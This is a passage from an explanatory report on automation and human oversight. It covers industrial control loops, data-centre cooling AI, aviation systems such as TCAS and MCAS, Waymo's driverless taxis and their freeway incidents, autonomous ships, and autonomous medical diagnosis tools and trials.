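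Sites with many robots still need people. Axios (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the average number of employees per Amazon facility was the lowest in 16 years. But Amazon said that its newest robotic warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, needed 30 percent more staff in maintenance, reliability and engineering. Work at such sites shifts from handling parcels towards maintaining the machines.

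### Loops, optimisers and emergency stops

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations rely on *feedback loops* instead of just repeating a fixed sequence, because temperatures, pressures and raw materials keep changing. In a feedback loop, a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target, and a valve or motor corrects the difference.

The most common controller is called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. Suppose it has to keep the liquid in a tank at a target level by opening and closing an outlet valve. If *e* is the measured level minus the target, the controller adjusts the valve by

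*K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*d(d*e*/d*t*)

The first term responds to the present error. If *K*ₚ is 2 and the level is 4 percentage points too high, this term opens the valve by 8 points. The second term adds up past errors, so it keeps opening the valve if the level stays too high. The third term responds to how fast the level is changing, which helps prevent overshooting. Engineers choose the target and the three constants, and the controller then makes every adjustment.

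Many plants have an optimiser above these loops. It uses a mathematical model to predict how the plant will respond and gives the loops new targets as conditions change. For example, it might lower a temperature target to save fuel while keeping the product pure enough to sell.

Safety systems work alongside both. An *interlock* prevents an action unless certain conditions hold. For example, it can keep a pump from starting while its outlet is closed. An emergency shutdown system can stop the process when a measurement reaches a dangerous level. Like a circuit breaker on an exchange, it applies limits that people chose in advance, without having to identify the cause of the problem. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese supplier of control systems, says its main plant control system works together with such safety equipment.

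### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Data centres use a great deal of electricity to cool their computers, and managing cooling equipment such as fans, pumps and chillers is much like managing an industrial plant. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced software that recommended changes to the cooling. According to MIT Technology Review (2018), managers decided whether to apply each recommendation, and the system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 percent.

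The operators reported that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could make similar savings without that work. In response, the software was given direct control of the cooling at several data centres, as Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the software picks the combination predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. It does this 288 times a day at each site, without human approval.

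Operators write a list of safety constraints, and the AI checks its chosen actions against that list. The data centre's local control system then checks the actions against its own constraints before carrying them out. The AI also rejects actions when its predictions are too uncertain. If the AI breaks a constraint, the cooling automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can turn the AI off at any time, and the cooling then runs on conventional rules.

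When direct control began, cooling was 12 percent more efficient than before. After nine months the improvement was about 30 percent, still below the 40 percent from the advisory system. Gamble and Gao explain that Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrower operating range, accepting smaller energy savings for the sake of safety, and planned to widen the range later. The software made the individual decisions within limits that people set.

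### Two valves in Yokkaichi

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, went through a similar change. Its owner, now called ENEOS Materials, uses distillation towers there to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. On one tower, neither PID controllers nor the optimiser above them could keep the liquid level steady while making the most of waste heat. Operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which the magazine produced with Yokogawa's support.

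Yokogawa and the plant's engineers trained a reinforcement learning program on a simulator, so its early mistakes could not damage the plant. If they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy saving, they trained it further. For the next six months, the program recommended valve settings and operators typed in those they accepted.

The program then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator took over during that time, and all the product met the required standard. Operators adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have had to make more than 3,300 adjustments.

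Yokogawa (2023) reported that in a longer trial that followed, the program handled outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year and used 40 percent less steam than manual control. The plant formally adopted it in March 2023. By 2026 the program had been running for more than four years, with pauses for maintenance, according to Control Global.

The supplier and its customer reported these results, and both have reasons to present the project favourably. The steam saving is relative to operators working by hand, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than conventional controllers where those already work. ENEOS deliberately left such controllers alone. The program controls only two valves on one tower in a large plant.

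The plant's engineers gave the program fixed limits and kept all the existing alarms and interlocks. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Operators could also stop the program and return to normal operation. At Google, conventional rules control the cooling if staff turn off the AI. In Yokkaichi, conventional control had never worked well on these two valves, so operators who stopped the program would have to adjust them by hand again.

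Operators understood the tower, had time to act and could press a stop button, but some still wanted permission before stopping the program. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators who asked whether it was all right to stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered.

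## When do machines steer aircraft, cars and ships without a human decision?

The operators in Yokkaichi had time to phone someone before stopping the AI, but a pilot on a collision course has only seconds. Manufacturers and regulators therefore have to decide in advance whether the person or the machine has final control. They have decided differently for different systems, and they changed some of those decisions only after people died.

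### Autopilots and automatic landing

An airliner's autopilot uses feedback loops to keep altitude, heading and speed at their targets. Pilots set the targets, often by entering a whole route before take-off, and change them when air traffic control gives a new instruction. The autopilot does most of the steering on a typical flight, but pilots supervise it and can disconnect it with a button.

Many airliners can also land automatically. A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with fare-paying passengers at Heathrow in 1965. Radio beams from the ground mark the runway's centre line and the correct angle of descent, and the autopilot follows both. At roughly 50 feet, it begins to raise the nose and reduce power to soften the touchdown. Airlines wanted the system for fog, when pilots may barely see the runway before they reach it. In good weather, pilots usually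 land by hand.

Pilots choose whether to use automatic landing, and they can abandon it and climb away, but they may have very little time to do so. In Munich in November 2011, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was landing automatically when a departing aircraft disturbed the centre-line beam it was following, and the 777 veered left just above the runway. The captain pressed the switch to climb away, but the wheels had already touched down, which disables the switch. The aircraft ran off one side of the runway, crossed back over it and stopped on the grass on the other side. Nobody was hurt. Controllers keep other aircraft away from the beam in fog, but they didn't have to that day because visibility was good enough, and the crew had not told them that the landing would be automatic.

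### Why pilots obey a machine over a controller

With the collision-avoidance system TCAS, the machine chooses the action and the pilot carries it out, which reverses the usual division of work. About once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance and altitude. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left before a possible collision. Two airliners flying straight at each other might close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. At cruising altitude, TCAS would warn both crews about 48 seconds before they met, when they were 12 nautical miles apart. At 35 seconds, it would instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The two units exchange radio messages so that their instructions don't conflict.

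Pilots should respond to a TCAS instruction within five seconds, normally by climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. In the remaining 30 seconds, each aircraft would move about 700 feet, leaving about 1,400 feet between them. But if one crew does the opposite of its TCAS instruction, the two aircraft can stay at the same height.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. The two aircraft had been on crossing paths at the same altitude. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and technicians had taken the main conflict-warning software offline for maintenance. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the DHL jet to descend. The controller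 didn't know about these instructions. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following TCAS would endanger the aircraft. While a crew is following a TCAS instruction, the controller is not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others.

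TCAS has this priority because its data are usually fresher than a controller's radar picture, and because it gives both crews compatible instructions without anyone having to speak. It isn't better than a controller at assessing traffic overall, since it has no information about the controller's plans and can't instruct pilots to turn. Its coordination only works if both crews obey, so a rule that let each pilot choose would have kept the danger that led to the deaths at Überlingen.

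Since 2009, the autopilot on some Airbus aircraft has been able to fly the TCAS manoeuvre, previously the pilot's job, while the crew watches.

### Acting before the pilot can

Fighter pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, in 2014. The software continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

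A jet diving at 45 degrees and 600 knots loses about 700 feet of height every second, so it drops about 1,400 feet if the pilot takes two seconds to grasp the situation. A system meant to keep the jet from hitting the ground therefore can't wait for the pilot's approval. But if it stepped in too early, it would disrupt low flying and tempt pilots to turn it off, so the designers made it wait until after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up.

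In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out during a hard turn, and the jet went into a steep dive. An instructor in another aircraft was shouting over the radio to recover when Auto GCAS pulled the jet up. By the early 2020s the Air Force had credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s. This claim is more convincing than most claims of prevented accidents, because the software acts so late that the pilot would probably not recover without it.

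### MCAS

Boeing's MCAS could also move an airliner's controls without a pilot's approval, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and weak oversight by the US regulator, the FAA.

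The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. It monitored the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because a wing stalls and loses lift if this angle is too large. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle seemed too large, MCAS tilted part of the tail to push the nose down.

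The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. When the sensor works, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle and the correction ends, but a faulty sensor can keep giving a high reading however far the nose drops. MCAS could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again.

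On the Lion Air flight, the system activated 26 times, according to AirInsight. Fortune (2018) reported that the pilots repeatedly moved the tail back, and that the aircraft stayed stable until about the last 30 seconds. Their corrections then became weaker, and the aircraft fell about 5,000 feet in 20 seconds.

Two cutout switches could have stopped MCAS permanently. The captain of the aircraft's previous flight had used them the night before and landed safely. But a crew must first recognize that the automatic trim is at fault, and Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. Indonesian investigators wrote, in a report quoted by The Independent, that its absence from manuals and training "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems".

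Boeing had also relied on pilots to respond quickly. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed response time as three seconds, while the House committee put it at four. In one Boeing simulator test, the response took more than ten seconds, as Courthouse News reported, and Boeing did not share that result with the FAA.

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots about the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew used them, but this also disabled the electric motor that pilots normally use to move the tail back into position. That left only a hand wheel, which the crew could not turn far enough because the aircraft was flying so fast. They switched the electric system back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

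People chose the sensor for Boeing's MCAS, the strength of its command and the rule for repeating it. But according to Roll Call's *House committee* (2020), the chief project engineer, who approved the design, did not know that MCAS depended on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

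Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019 and let it fly again only after Boeing had redesigned MCAS. The table compares the original and redesigned MCAS with Auto GCAS.

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS in 2018 | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Checks its data and turns itself off if they seem unreliable | One angle-of-attack sensor | Two sensors; turns itself off if they disagree |
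| Limits | One brief recovery, then returns control | Could repeat as long as the reading stayed high | Acts once per event, and pilots can always overpower it |
| Override | A switch on the stick | One switch paused it; two others stopped it but left only a hand wheel | Pulling back on the control column is enough |
| Pilots' knowledge | Pilots know what it does | Boeing left it out of the manuals | Manuals and simulator training cover it |

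Auto GCAS has more power over an aircraft than MCAS had, since it can roll a jet and pull up at about five times the force of gravity. MCAS was dangerous because it could activate repeatedly on one bad reading and leave a confused crew to find the right switches.

### Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Autoland can fly a small aircraft to an airport and land it when no one on board is able to. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses the airport and runway, announces its plans by radio, lowers the landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

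Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine aircraft flying from Aspen lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. It broadcast an automated message to controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, and they cleared other traffic out of the way.

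Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said they decided to leave Autoland on because of cloud, ice, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The operator described the system as "binary (all-or-nothing)", so the pilots could not keep some of its functions and take back others. The landing shows that Autoland can handle a real emergency from start to finish. It is weaker evidence about what happens when nobody can step in, because two pilots were watching throughout and decided not to intervene.

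### What a driverless taxi decides

A driverless taxi has no one in the driver's seat. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. Its software controls when the cars brake, which lane they use and when they pull into a gap in traffic. Passengers choose the destination, and Waymo decides which roads its cars may use and in what conditions.

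The car industry has its own scale of automation, separate from Sheridan and Verplank's. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road at all times, even when the car is steering. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. (IIHS is a road-safety institute that US insurers fund.)

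Waymo also employs people who help the cars from a distance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. These workers do not watch the cars continuously. When a car's software has low confidence about a situation, it sends them a question and can use or reject the answer. Only a specialist team in the United States can move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

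Remote staff could not prevent most crashes even if they were watching. Waymo says signals to its staff abroad typically take a quarter of a second each way. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 44 feet a second, so if a person needs two seconds to look and respond, the car travels 110 feet before the response arrives.

But when a car stops and asks a remote worker for help, the answer can decide what it does next. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a worker in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. These findings, from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), are preliminary. Stopping was correct and the worker's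 answer was wrong, but the car also failed to reject that answer. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to fix a wider fault in how they behaved around school buses, and the worker did not make up for that fault.

It is unclear how often the cars need such help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose this. Waymo's own figures give a rough upper limit of about one question every six miles, since seventy people working around the clock could answer about 700,000 one-minute questions a week, and the fleet was driving more than four million miles a week. The true rate may be far lower. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Whether it would depends on the kind of help, because a worker who identifies a school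 bus has more influence than one who tells a parked car where to wait.

### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026 and were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers.

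The count for Waymo comes from reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The human figure comes from police records in the same areas. Waymo adjusts these records by giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and by raising the number of injury crashes because an estimated 32 percent are not reported to the police. Without the increase for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

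The insurers' institute independently reached a similar result, though with older data. It compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Crashes serious enough that a person would report them to the police were 68 percent less frequent. In Austin, these crashes were 4 percent more frequent, but Waymo had driven little there.

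The comparison itself is open to stronger objections than the company's interest in the result. In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs points out that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars are safer than an alert, sober person. Waymo's cars also tend to use slower roads. In the institute's study, half of their crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The cars often drive empty between rides, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes, so fewer people are on board to be injured.

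However, an empty car can still hit a pedestrian, and Waymo reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The gap is too wide for these objections to explain easily. Deaths are too rare to compare reliably, because at the US rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, average drivers would have caused only about three over Waymo's distance.

The figures also describe the whole service, including the remote staff and Waymo's choice of roads, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways.

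### Off the freeway

Waymo's problems in 2026 were mostly on freeways. In April and May its cars drove into construction zones 13 times, six times in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. According to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software might fail to recognise a zone or wrongly give priority to avoiding other hazards. One passenger described the car speeding up between construction signs while police chased it. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to change the software, and resumed freeway rides in July.

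Despite the changes, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

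Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* gives details from the filings. The first recall concerns 11 cases since 1 October in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive on 6 November, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November, and it tightened the restrictions. As of 20 November, the company was still working on a permanent fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

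The second recall concerns a crash in May. A car stopped when a police officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the traffic cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. A human driver would normally remember that the officer had said to wait. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

No one was hurt in the closed lanes, and the ban doesn't contradict the crash statistics, which compare driving on ordinary streets. Cars with a low average crash rate can still have a rare fault that might kill a group of road workers. Unlike a human driver's mistake, a software fault may be shared by every car running the same software, so one bad rule can send three cars into the same closure.

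Regulators and Waymo managers can stop the whole fleet, but as with a trading firm's kill switch, stopping it can't undo the action that prompted the stop. On Interstate 280, a patrol officer had to stop the car from outside. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company because there is no driver to fine.

### Ships without crews

People have much more time to act at sea. Two cargo ships six nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots will meet in 12 minutes, long enough for someone on shore to study the situation and change course. A remote operator could therefore often make the final decision at sea when one could not on a road, as long as the connection holds.

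Ships have had automatic steering for about a century, but it mostly holds a course that someone has chosen. Avoiding other ships is harder to automate. Under the international collision regulations, when two powered vessels are crossing, the one with the other on its right must usually give way. A program can apply that rule, but the regulations also require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" and the precautions that ordinary seamanship calls for. Those requirements are harder to put into code.

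Most trials of autonomous ships have involved small vessels or kept a crew on board. The *Mayflower Autonomous Ship*, a 15-metre research vessel, crossed the Atlantic in 2022 with nobody aboard, although mechanical faults forced it to divert. In the same year, Japanese companies tested automatic navigation on container ships and a large car ferry, with crews ready to take over. Norway's electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* also began commercial service in 2022 with a crew, which its owner planned to remove in stages. These trials show that software can navigate a ship for long stretches, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle a fire or an engine failure far from port, which crews now deal with.

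The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships. It distinguishes four degrees of autonomy: ships whose crews have some automated help, remotely controlled ships with crews, remotely controlled ships without crews, and ships whose software makes the decisions by itself. Under a timetable from June 2025, its safety committee was to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

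The agency's working group agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master responsible for it, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master might be on shore but must be able to intervene when necessary. How many ships one master could realistically look after at once is not yet settled.

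## Which medical diagnoses are made without a doctor?

A diagnosis is rarely needed within seconds, so a doctor usually has time to check the software's findings. When no doctor checks them, a company, hospital or regulator has decided that the software can be used without one, often because specialists are scarce.

Medical software diagnoses without a doctor only when the patient gets its result without any clinician having examined the evidence. The best-documented example is an eye test for people with diabetes. Other software advises a clinician, who then makes the diagnosis, or sorts cases, which affects how soon and how closely a clinician looks at each one.

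### An eye test with no eye doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised LumineticsCore, an AI system that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, for use in ordinary clinics. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but early treatment usually prevents this. About half of Americans with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, according to an FDA statement quoted in Digital Diagnostics' *FDA permits marketing of LumineticsCore® (formerly known as IDx-DR)*.

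A clinic staff member photographs each eye twice with a particular model of retinal camera. One program checks whether the four photographs show the right area and whether the focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If they aren't, the staff member finds out within seconds and tries again. After three failed attempts, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try three more times.

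A diagnostic program then runs separate detectors for the signs an eye doctor would look for, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Most of the detectors are neural networks, which the developers trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another learned model combines the detectors' outputs into a single result. According to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*, the clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist if the software detects "more than mild" retinopathy, and otherwise test the patient again in 12 months.

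In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye and were given four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and readers at a specialist centre graded them without knowing the software's results.

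Complete results were available for 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software detected it in 173 of them. The published *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease who test positive, was 87.2 percent. The *specificity*, the share of people without it who test negative, was 90.7 percent after a statistical correction. Another 33 people, about 4 percent of those with an expert grade, got no diagnosis because their photographs were never good enough. Ten of them had the disease, so a clinic can't assume that a patient without a result is healthy.

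The number of mistakes also depends on how common the disease is. The table uses the trial's accuracy to estimate results for 1,000 people with usable photographs, both at the trial's disease rate of about 24 percent and at a lower rate.

| Result for 1,000 people | 24% have the disease | 10% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly referred | 209 | 87 |
| Missed, and told to return in a year | 31 | 13 |
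| Wrongly referred | 71 | 84 |
| Correctly told to return in a year | 689 | 816 |

At the trial's rate, three quarters of the people referred have the disease, compared with about half at the lower rate. The trial's rate is probably too high for an ordinary clinic, because the organisers began seeking out people with poorly controlled diabetes partway through. Without these people, 97 of 500 participants, or about 19 percent, had the disease.

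Most of the missed cases were moderate. The software caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed that their sight was in danger, so most of the people it missed could still be diagnosed at the yearly retest, if they came back. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the software can be useful even though it misses some cases.

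The software looks for only one disease, though. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma. Six of them got a negative result, but an eye doctor might have noticed the hollow.

The trial was paid for by the company that makes the system, which Abràmoff founded. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the company away from it until the end, so it is unlikely that anyone adjusted the system to suit the results.

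### Who answers for the result, and how many people get one?

Clinicians still have to order the test, explain the result and arrange any treatment, as a Digital Diagnostics executive told the trade association AdvaMed in a July 2026 interview. A doctor who distrusts a negative result can refer the patient anyway. But nobody at the clinic has to check the reading, and many family doctors would not know how to. The maker set the threshold for a positive result, and the FDA limited the test to people aged 22 or over who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

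The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says that the maker also accepts contractual liability for the system instead of leaving it with clinicians, and calls this arrangement exceptional. A trading firm, by contrast, remains responsible for an algorithm it bought from someone else. A clinic would presumably still be responsible if it forgot to send a referral.

Few people get a diagnosis this way. American insurers have had a billing code for stand-alone retinal AI, 92229, since 2021. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched a large database of US insurance claims and found about 15,000 uses of the code up to June 2023, in a country with more than 30 million diabetics. The database doesn't cover everyone, and clinics may not bill for every test, but the true number would have to be many times higher for such testing to be common. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy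 and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites a study covering 2019 to 2023 in which fewer than 5 percent of diabetic patients had AI screening. The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but that figure doesn't measure how often they use it.

Digital Diagnostics advertises that the system "avoided 91% of unnecessary specialty visits" in the trial. The 91% figure is the system's specificity, and it includes patients who would never have gone to a specialist.

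Other companies now sell similar tests for diabetic retinopathy. The FDA cleared one called EyeArt in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of another, AEYE-DS, in over 1,200 patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes how Digital Diagnostics tested a version of its own test for the disease with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye.

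### Reports on healthy patients

Companies in Europe have taken a different approach, letting software report without a doctor only when an image looks normal. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It analyses chest X-rays and writes the final report when it calculates a very high probability that nothing is wrong. All other X-rays go to a radiologist, so the software doesn't diagnose disease on its own.

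Danish researchers led by Louis Plesner tested ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. It would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or about 8 percent of all the X-rays, and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. The radiologists' original reports mentioned an abnormality in only about 72 percent of the abnormal X-rays, although radiologists sometimes leave out trivial findings on purpose. ChestLink made few mistakes largely because it left more than nine in ten X-rays to people. A hospital could lower the threshold for clearing X-rays to save more work, but ChestLink would then miss more disease.

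Breast screening may be next. The German company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal screening mammograms without a radiologist in 32 countries, according to Blake's *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (2026). Certification allows Vara to sell the software but doesn't oblige anyone to use it, and European guidelines still recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram.

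The United States has been more cautious about images that radiologists normally read. In June 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to Aidoc software that drafts reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). This status speeds up the agency's review but doesn't allow the software to be sold, and the software's reports are preliminary.

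### 1,614 entries, few of them autonomous

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries up to June 2026, including a record 335 from 2025, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). People often cite the list as evidence of how much medicine AI has taken over, but it contains only about 1,195 different devices because new versions of old products get their own entries. A quarter of the entries are scanners, ultrasound machines and other imaging equipment whose AI may only sharpen the picture.

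The list doesn't record whether a clinician has to check the result. In *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026) sorted an earlier version by function and found that 57.5 percent of entries interpreted images or signals, or helped to produce the images. Another 28 percent gave alerts, risk scores or predictions to inform a clinician's decision. A typical interpretation product in the first group marks a suspicious spot for a radiologist, who decides what it is. Radiology accounts for 76 percent of the list, while eye care, the field with the best-known stand-alone tests, has just ten entries.

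FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* includes products that give results straight to consumers, such as Apple's hypertension notification feature, which it dates to September 2025. The feature checks data from a watch for signs of high blood pressure and, if it finds them, suggests that the wearer measure their blood pressure properly. No doctor sees the data before the wearer is notified, but the notification isn't a diagnosis.

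### How many radiologists read a mammogram?

Software that sorts cases can change medicine a good deal without diagnosing anyone. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how a program gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth. The program also marked suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or higher, but radiologists looked at the images without the marks first. Radiologists decided whether to call a woman back, though they had instructions to recall the riskiest 1 percent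 unless the alarm was obviously false.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) contains the final results. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts, and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the workload figures.

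| | AI group | Ordinary screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms. This is strong evidence that sorting by software can save work without making screening worse.

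The evidence that AI prevents later cancers is weaker. Cancers that appear between screenings, called *interval cancers*, were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The trial showed only that the rate was unlikely to be more than 20 percent higher with AI, the limit its designers had set in advance.

The table also shows that the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help show how many were of each kind.

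At least one radiologist still had to read every mammogram, so Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". But the software determined which women got a second reader, and a radiologist who knows that a mammogram scored 2 may look at it less carefully. Most of the readers were experienced, and all the mammograms were taken on one type of machine, so a clinic with less experienced staff or different equipment might not do as well.

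### A sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases

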